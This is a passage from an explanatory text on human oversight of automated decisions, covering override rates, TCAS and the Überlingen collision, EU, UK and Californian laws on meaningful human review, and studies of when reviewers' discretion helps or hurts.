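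An override rate mixes good overrides with bad ones:

*override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those overridden) + (share that are right × share of those overridden)*

Three invented job centres each assign 10,000 profiles, and their clerks change 50 of them, or 0.5%:

| | Wrong profiles at first | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones spoiled | Wrong profiles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
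| Accurate software, alert clerks | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, powerless clerks | 2,000 | 50 | 0 | 1,950 |
| Decent software, clerks with bad judgment | 300 | 0 | 50 | 350 |

An auditor could not tell these offices apart by their override rates alone, and a high rate is just as ambiguous. Allegheny County thought that 61% agreement with its flag was too low, and considered "a stronger approach" to raise it. The county pointed out that staff often turned away older children with long histories because the report, of truancy for example, did not sound like abuse. Hospital data showed that these children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. But one supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that truancy doesn't put a 15-year-old at high risk. Staff were asking whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted what might happen over two years. Nobody can say whether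 such an override is a mistake until the county decides which question matters.

The count can also miss covert overrides. One screener in Allegheny was careful not to select too many allegations if that might raise the score unfairly. A Polish clerk's choice of a more convenient answer from the list is also a covert override, as are the hidden hours in Amazon's warehouses.

When a caseworker's decision agrees with the score, it may be a coincidence rather than a sign that the caseworker used the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed very high or low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

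To find out why an override rate is low, an agency could ask clerks to record their own view before they see the software's answer, and again in confidence afterwards. It could have outside experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the result. It could also drop the demand for written reasons in some offices, chosen by lot. The likely results differ:

| | Accurate software | Powerless clerks | Clerks who defer by habit |
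|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's view before seeing the answer | Usually matches | Often differs | Often differs |
| Clerk's confidential view afterwards | Usually matches | Often differs | Usually matches |
| Experts' decisions | Usually match | Often differ | Often differ |
| Overrides once reasons are optional | Stay rare | Rise | Stay rare |

The last test would miss clerks who are short of time or afraid of their manager for some other reason, so finding no difference would not prove that the software was accurate. Agencies can also measure what the score adds by withholding it in some cases, as in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection. Workers there investigated low-risk Black children less disproportionately when they could see the score.

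The complaints from Polish job centres make it more likely that clerks there rarely overruled profiles because they had little power to do so than because the profiles were accurate. The complaints aren't conclusive, though, because an accurate profile can still be useless to a clerk trying to find someone a job. The government could have estimated much better how many profiles were wrong by having clerks from another town redo a few hundred without seeing the originals.

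## Pilots who must obey a collision-avoidance system

Clerks in Polish job centres could overrule their software but seldom did. Airline pilots must obey their collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller orders something else, yet radar data show that they often don't. These binding instructions are much easier to defend than an insurer's target for the length of a nursing stay, because a crew that ignores them may steer into the aircraft it is trying to avoid.

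### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a computer on board an aircraft that works without help from the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how it operates above 20,000 feet:

1. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
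2. Every second, TCAS estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest.
3. When 48 seconds remain, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but should not manoeuvre yet.
4. When 35 seconds remain, they hear an instruction such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
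5. The pilot switches off the autopilot and, within five seconds, starts to climb or descend, aiming for 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, a further instruction raises the rate to 2,500.
6. After the danger has passed, the crew hear "clear of conflict" and return to their assigned height.

Pilots call the instruction in the fourth step a *resolution advisory*, but it is binding.

The timing depends mainly on a simple division:

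*time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed*

Two aircraft that are 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots, for example, have 36 seconds.

Coordination matters because the distance between the aircraft depends on what both crews do. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and each crew takes five seconds to react to a warning given 35 seconds before their closest approach. In the remaining 30 seconds, an aircraft climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute moves 750 feet, ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate.

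| What the crews do | Vertical gap when they pass |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1,500 feet |
| One follows it and the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One follows it and the other does the opposite | None |

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles.

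A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. He did not realise that technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through.

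| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Boeing's crew hear "descend, descend". The Tupolev's crew, who have just started down, hear "climb, climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew hear "increase descent" |
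| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew hear "increase climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

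The Tupolev's regular copilot questioned the descent, but he had almost no authority. An instructor was in command that night, and the copilot sat behind the other pilots with no official duties. Three seconds after the first climb instruction, he said, "It says climb." The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second order ended the discussion. The copilot spoke up again eight seconds before the collision, and nobody acted on it.

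### Why the captain followed the controller

The captain had reasons to trust the controller, who had mentioned the other aircraft, sounded urgent and repeated the order. The BFU thinks the captain may also have doubted TCAS, or not known that the other crew would normally get the opposite instruction.

The written rules did not settle the matter:

- The Tupolev's manual described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional one. It also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.
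- The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but said that pilots must follow it.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" in one document. In another, it said that they must avoid opposite manoeuvres.

The two crews' training also differed. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator, and according to their airline neither had received a TCAS alert in service. The Boeing's pilots had simulator training. Its captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, and he began to descend about two seconds after the instruction.

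Russia disagreed with parts of the findings in a statement that BFU (2004) published with the report. It argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have climbed, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. But the crew had barely left 36,000 feet when the first climb instruction came, and they did not reach 35,500 feet until nearly 20 seconds later.

Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew were on the same frequency, heard the controller order the Tupolev down, and could have avoided the collision. This objection is harder to answer because levelling off might well have saved everyone. But the Boeing's captain had only seconds to work out that the other crew was disobeying TCAS. A rule that let him act on such a guess would let the other crew do the same, and if both reversed direction, they would again be heading for the same height.

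BFU blamed the captain and the controller, but it also listed as causes the contradictory rules and the Zurich managers' tolerance of one-person night shifts. The Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### How the rules changed

The Überlingen collision followed an earlier warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's order conflicted with TCAS. The incident injured passengers and crew. The investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

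ICAO's 1997 training guidance already contained the better rule, that a pilot who gets conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. ICAO (2002) quoted this guidance in a letter to governments that August. However, the guidance was an attachment to a letter, and the operating procedures still left the choice to the pilot.

New procedures from ICAO (2003) removed most of that choice. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's order, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duties in British law.

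Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft or a warning of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground takes precedence. They must comply even if they think they can see the other aircraft, because the one in sight may not be the one that triggered the instruction, and its position is hard to judge at night.

Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the earlier clearance. This works only if the controller hears the report, and the Zurich controller did not. BFU therefore recommended developing an automatic signal to the ground.

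### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) used radar recordings from the core of European airspace to check whether pilots follow the system's instructions. In nine million flight hours, according to Drozdowski and Michalski's summary in *What's Going On Up There?*, pilots followed only 38% of instructions, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

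Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, so many crews were probably slow rather than defiant. An aircraft that is climbing fast when its crew hear "descend" will also keep rising for a moment, however quickly they react. But pilots still flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly.

Strict definitions can make compliance look worse than it is. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots fully complied in 68% of test runs but, on average, complied for 96.6% of the time that an instruction was active.

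Even so, some of the failures are dangerous. In 2015, EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close en route. Seven were in the most severe category, and in two of those a crew had failed to follow TCAS and only luck prevented a collision.

The radar study did not look into pilots' reasons, as SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes. Other sources suggest several:

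- **Lack of practice:** SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training covers some rarer instructions only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.
- **Misunderstanding:** "adjust vertical speed" always meant climbing or descending more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse, Learmount reports.
- **Trust in controllers:** Learmount also describes a Boeing 767 pilot who obeyed a controller's order to climb when TCAS called for a descent. The aircraft passed an Airbus with 400 feet of vertical separation.

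The last case closely resembles Überlingen, and a clearer rule might not have prevented it. Pilots spend their careers obeying controllers and may never have followed a TCAS instruction outside a simulator.

Automation could help with slow or imprecise responses, and Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow instructions. In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, automating the response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which an aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have distrusted a manoeuvre that seemed to take them towards the danger. A training programme was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

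### When obedience makes sense

The strongest reason to obey TCAS is that two crews must avoid making the same move. Climbing and descending may be equally safe, as long as one crew climbs and the other descends. If each crew chose at random, they would make the same move half the time, and better judgment would not help much, because the right choice depends on what the other crew does. A nurse who refuses to follow a sepsis protocol does not have to coordinate that choice with a nurse in another hospital.

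TCAS also uses information that the people involved lack. At night, neither crew at Überlingen could reliably judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye. Even if the controller had been watching his screen, which refreshed every 12 seconds, he would first have seen the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision. The BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. NaviHealth's case managers, however, had the patient's records as well as the prediction.

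Pilots have too little time to escalate, but a lack of time does not by itself justify obedience. The way Cigna arranged its doctors' work left them about a second per claim. The company could have given them longer, whereas nobody can give pilots more time when two aircraft are converging.

It helps that the task is narrow. TCAS works from measured distances and heights, and its instructions concern only vertical movement. A needless instruction usually does little harm, since the crew climb or descend a short way and then return. By contrast, a patient who loses rehabilitation because of a wrong prediction may not get another chance at it.

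The system must also be well tested, and its designers must fix faults quickly because pilots are not allowed to work around them. TCAS had one such fault at Überlingen. The software could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same height, so it did not reverse them. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. According to EUROCONTROL's analysis, the modified software would have reversed the instructions and kept the aircraft far enough apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

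Airlines seem to neglect training more often than any other condition. Pilots who only have to obey still need it, because they must recognise a rare instruction, disregard the controller's familiar voice and start the right manoeuvre within five seconds. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* attributes several early problems with these systems to deficient crew training.

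### The pilot's emergency authority

Pilots must obey TCAS, but they also have an unusually broad power to break other rules. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain the final authority on the operation of an aircraft in the United States. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as the emergency requires. The captain must send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. American nuclear plants have a similar provision for emergencies.

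The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) also requires a pilot who uses this power to depart from a controller's clearance to tell the controller as soon as possible and get a new one. The pilot can therefore act before explaining, whereas Melissa Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval before she could override a sepsis alert. Supervisors in Allegheny County had to justify every override of a flag in writing.

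Having to report a decision afterward can still deter people who expect punishment for an honest mistake. But under the American rule, the captain can act during an emergency without asking permission, and regulators can examine the decision later, when they know more.

The rule to follow TCAS covers an emergency that engineers anticipated and could test thousands of times, while § 91.3 covers those that nobody wrote a procedure for, such as an unusual combination of failures. Emergency authority would have been little use to the Tupolev's captain, who already believed he was free to choose between the controller and TCAS. He needed a clear rule about which to follow, practised in advance.

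## Laws that require an overseer with the power to say no

American law gives an airline captain final authority in an emergency. Laws on automated decisions about customers and workers have usually started by requiring only that a person take some part in the decision. A company can meet that requirement by paying someone to click "approve", so courts, regulators and lawmakers have had to decide when such a person counts as taking part.

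### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan or ending a driver's access to work. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

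Article 22 covers simple software as well as AI, but not decisions with real human involvement. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems will fall outside it for that reason, and that people affected by those systems may learn little about them. European regulators' guidelines say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

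The easiest cases are decisions made without any human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed. It says its current policies include human review and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

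If an Uber employee had clicked a button before each suspension, the regulator would have had to decide whether that counted as meaningful human involvement. The Amsterdam appeal court faced that question in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court disagreed and found that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had. After that ruling, a company that relies on human reviewers should expect to have to show that they are qualified to make the decisions.

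### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated scores for how likely people were to repay loans, and a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a March 2025 letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government concluded that Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even when a person takes the final step.

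As a result, a bank can no longer take a score outside Article 22 by having an employee pass on the result. The principle could matter well beyond lending. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on oversight by the EU data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over who could enter a rehabilitation programme, but often followed the rating. The briefing recommends that organisations presume a system is automated when staff rely heavily on it, though it offers this as practical advice, not legal interpretation.

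Determining when a person "draws strongly" on a score is harder. A low override rate is not enough to establish this, as the Polish job centres showed, so a regulator would need evidence of how staff worked as well as what they decided.

The ruling also left open what happens when a score only selects people for a closer look. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies could lawfully use automated risk selection without a specific law, as long as they had checked it for discrimination and a person then meaningfully assessed each case.

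### What the Dutch regulator looks for

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft guide that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published for consultation in March 2025, describes such an assessment in unusually concrete terms. Reviewers should be able to consider information that the software lacks. For example, software may flag a warehouse employee for clocking in late, but a reviewer can see that the employee had a dentist's appointment.

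The draft also treats obstacles to an override as evidence that the human role is weak. In one example, a manager sees at once that software has linked a poor-performance alert to the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. In another, an insurer's intermediary tells reviewers not to decide in favor of policyholders too often. The regulator also discusses the Polish clerks, whose handbook warned them that the system recorded every change.

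The regulator wants organisations to let reviewers overrule the software without penalising them for mistakes, while still checking the quality of their work. Those aims can conflict if a quality check leads to dismissal, which may weaken a reviewer's authority, as Facebook's moderators found with their accuracy scores. Using the check for coaching leaves that authority intact.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and ongoing monitoring of measures such as override rates. The guidance is not legislation, however, and nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according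 to PPC Land.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act directly requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, so a company can't escape the duty by adding a person to the process. High-risk uses include hiring and managing workers, deciding who gets public benefits, scoring creditworthiness and sorting emergency calls. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

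Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

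Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. The duty falls on the employer, which is usually the only party that can meet it, because a software company can build an override button but can't stop a manager from punishing the person who presses it.

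The Act has three weaknesses for scripted overseers. Neither article mentions time, although an inspector could reasonably argue that "support" includes it. Making people aware of automation bias may achieve little, since experience did not stop the radiologists in the mammogram experiment from following wrong suggestions. The Act also covers only systems that infer their outputs, not software that only applies rules written by people. A call-handling script built as a fixed tree of questions could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it leaves the call handler less discretion than an AI system would.

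These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

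### Protection for the person who overrides

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than the AI Act in protecting overseers from punishment. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Article 10 requires each platform to have enough staff to oversee the effects of its automated decisions on workers. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". They must also have protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing it.

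Suppose a platform's software wants to suspend a courier for late deliveries, and the employee reviewing the case sees that a restaurant caused the delays. The employee must be able to cancel the suspension, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If the platform set a target like naviHealth's, an employee disciplined for missing it would have a strong argument that the platform had broken the rule.

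Article 10 contains three other duties:

1. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives.
2. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must act to prevent more such decisions, by changing the system or abandoning it if necessary.
3. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm.

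The duty to change a faulty system goes further than the appeals available to Facebook's moderators. Article 11 also gives a right to have the platform review a decision and reply within two weeks.

Some evidence suggests that account closures need this kind of check. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. As with insurance appeals, the second figure is not an error rate for all deactivations.

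The protection for overseers has limits too. A platform that wants to dismiss someone who overrides too often can cite low productivity, and the employee then has to show the real reason. The directive also applies only to platforms, so it doesn't protect team leaders in ordinary call centres or most warehouse managers.

### Who met the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on the count in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed the same countries except Lithuania.

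Haász reports that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. According to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026), most of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027. France said in advance that it would be late. Germany was one of eight countries without a published draft, although its upper house had asked the government for a bill in September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

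The delay matters most for overseers. Couriers and drivers in countries that are late in passing a national law can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies without one. But the GDPR doesn't protect a reviewer who sides with them, so in most of the EU a platform's reviewer still has only whatever protection ordinary employment law gives.

### Britain and the American states

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and could in principle use them to set a minimum review time.

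The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already asked for much of this in its guidance on AI. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh factors beyond it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This puts the burden on the company to keep evidence of those assessments.

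The British test is clearer than the EU's, but passing it matters less because the Act lets companies fully automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell people and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A company that can openly do without a reviewer has less reason to employ a token one. The person affected may prefer this to a sham review, but will have to ask before anybody looks at the case. According to PPC Land, the European Commission proposed a similar loosening of Article 22 in November 2025.

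In the United States, most of the rules come from the states, and the rules on medical reviewers are a separate group. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a broad bill on automated management. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, and required human review when they relied on it primarily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

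California's privacy regulations contain one of the most exact definitions of a real overseer. They restrict technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including those about hiring, pay and dismissal. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business avoids these rules only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Cigna's batch signatures would fail the review requirement, however much authority the doctors had.

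California and several other states also regulate warehouse quotas. The California law requires employers to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The law would help a worker who doesn't know how Amazon calculates her rate, but it doesn't give her manager any new power to reject the software's warning.

### What an inspector could check

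| Law | What the human must have | Specific protection for overriding |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence over the decision | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Competence, training and authority to override | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | No |
| California privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output, review of relevant information, authority to change the decision | No |

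None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a required override rate. The closest numerical rule is in the AI Act. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though each check could take only a second.

There are good reasons for laws not to set a fixed review time or override rate. The Dutch regulator's draft states that "there is no ideal time unit", because the time needed depends on the decision. A required override rate would be worse. If software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong and the law requires overrides in 3% of cases, reviewers have to change 300 decisions, and at least 200 of those changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

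An inspector can still do a good deal without a legal minimum. Payroll and case records give an upper limit on how long reviewers can have spent:

*longest possible average time per case = reviewers' total working time ÷ number of cases*

Five reviewers who work seven hours each and close 4,200 cases in a day can't have averaged more than 30 seconds per case. That is too short if a proper review means reading a ten-page file. The Dutch regulator suggests estimating how long a proper review takes by going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented cases if necessary. An inspector could use the same exercise to see whether a reviewer knows how to override the system and what happens next.

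Authority is harder to check from documents, because companies rarely write down that they punish overrides. Performance targets, bonus rules and disciplinary files are better evidence than an oversight policy. The judge in the Lokken case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of this kind. Fear of punishment is also rarely recorded, so an inspector at UC Davis would have had to talk to Melissa Beebe as well as read the hospital's policy.

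## Designing an oversight role for AI systems

Letting overseers say no improves decisions only if they use that power well, and people often don't. The teachers RTI observed spoiled more lessons than they improved. An employer designing an oversight role therefore has to consider the quality of the overseer's judgment as well as their freedom to use it.

### When discretion makes decisions worse

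Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire any applicant. The researchers counted an *exception* whenever a manager hired someone and left a better-rated applicant unhired.

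Turnover was a constant problem for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, the first weeks of which were paid training. At locations with an average rate of exceptions, the test lengthened stays by about 26%. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was only about 9%. Across the 445 managers, a one-standard-deviation rise in exceptions was also associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter.

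Hoffman and colleagues found no sign in output per hour that managers were picking people who would leave sooner but work faster, though they had that measure for only about a quarter of hires. They also compared red-rated workers hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants from the same pool who were passed over at first and hired in a later month. The better-rated applicants stayed 12% to 14% longer.

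The firms did not assign discretion at random. The data also leave out job offers that applicants turned down, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had refused would look like one who ignored the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. But the result is an average. Some exceptions were probably good, and a firm that banned all exceptions would lose those too.

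Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used random assignment. They asked 292 people, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each teenager and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

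The people who could adjust did slightly worse, missing by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4, but they felt more confident. They corrected large errors less than small ones, which is the reverse of what an employer wants from an overseer. They changed 60% of the recommendations that contained large errors and 64% of those that contained small ones, and when they did change a badly wrong recommendation, they moved it less.

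One likely reason is that participants saw only the facts that the model had used, so they had no more basis than the model for identifying a teenager who would do far better than their profile suggested. Nobody told participants how accurate they had been, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes either. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary, says that the balance depends on the overseer's expertise and information. The Allegheny hotline staff had information beyond the score, and they noticed many of the scores that were too low. But extra information wasn't enough for the hiring managers, who got it from interviews.

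### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the problem goes beyond poor judgment. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that most of the evidence contradicts their central assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. Police in London, for example, believed a face-recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score.

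Green then argues that such policies can do harm. If critics object to an agency's plan to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, the agency can answer that a person will make the final decision. The objection then loses its force, even though the algorithm still makes the same mistakes. When one of them hurts somebody, the front-line worker gets the blame rather than the officials who chose the algorithm.

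Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in the Loomis case. The court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, provided they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to have one if judges may use it only to support sentences they would have chosen anyway.

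Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. If staff would have to override an algorithm constantly, the agency should fix it or drop it.

The argument is convincing where the review is a formality, as with Cigna's batches of denials. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar failure with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch these, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it. Still, where overseers do catch errors, some of the reassurance is deserved. Approving a system in advance can't replace overseers, because some faults appear only after launch, as in Allegheny County.

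### What an overseer is worth

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 20 of the errors but also overrides 19 correct decisions. That leaves 50 − 20 + 19 = 49 errors. If each case takes three minutes to check, the employer pays for 50 hours of work to reduce the number of errors by one.

The general calculation is:

*net benefit = (errors corrected × cost of a missed error) − (right decisions spoiled × cost of a wrong override) − cost of the overseer's time*

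This overseer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions. In the next table, those two rates stay fixed while the system's accuracy varies. The last column leaves out the overseer's time and counts a missed error as ten times as bad as a wrong override.

| Errors the system makes | Corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Change in total errors | Net benefit, in wrong overrides avoided |
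|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 16 more | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 fewer | 181 |
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 64 fewer | 784 |

A useful overseer can become harmful after a system upgrade, even if they work the same way as before, because a better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override. But if missing an error is much worse than a needless override, as when a nurse checks for a dangerous dose, even the overseer in the first row may be worth having. Conversely, if a wrong override is ten times as harmful as a missed error, the overseer in the middle row does a lot of damage, which is one reason pilots must obey TCAS.

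Employers can improve the result by choosing which cases the overseer sees. Suppose the system gives its lowest confidence scores to 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the overseer checks only those 200, and corrects errors and wrongly changes right decisions at the same rates as before, they will correct 16 errors and introduce about 3. This is a net reduction of 13 errors instead of one, in a fifth of the time.

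The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against assuming that a system will hand over the cases it can't handle, since it may not detect them. The overseer should also see a small random sample of the remaining cases, or nobody will learn about the errors in them.

### Freedom to override

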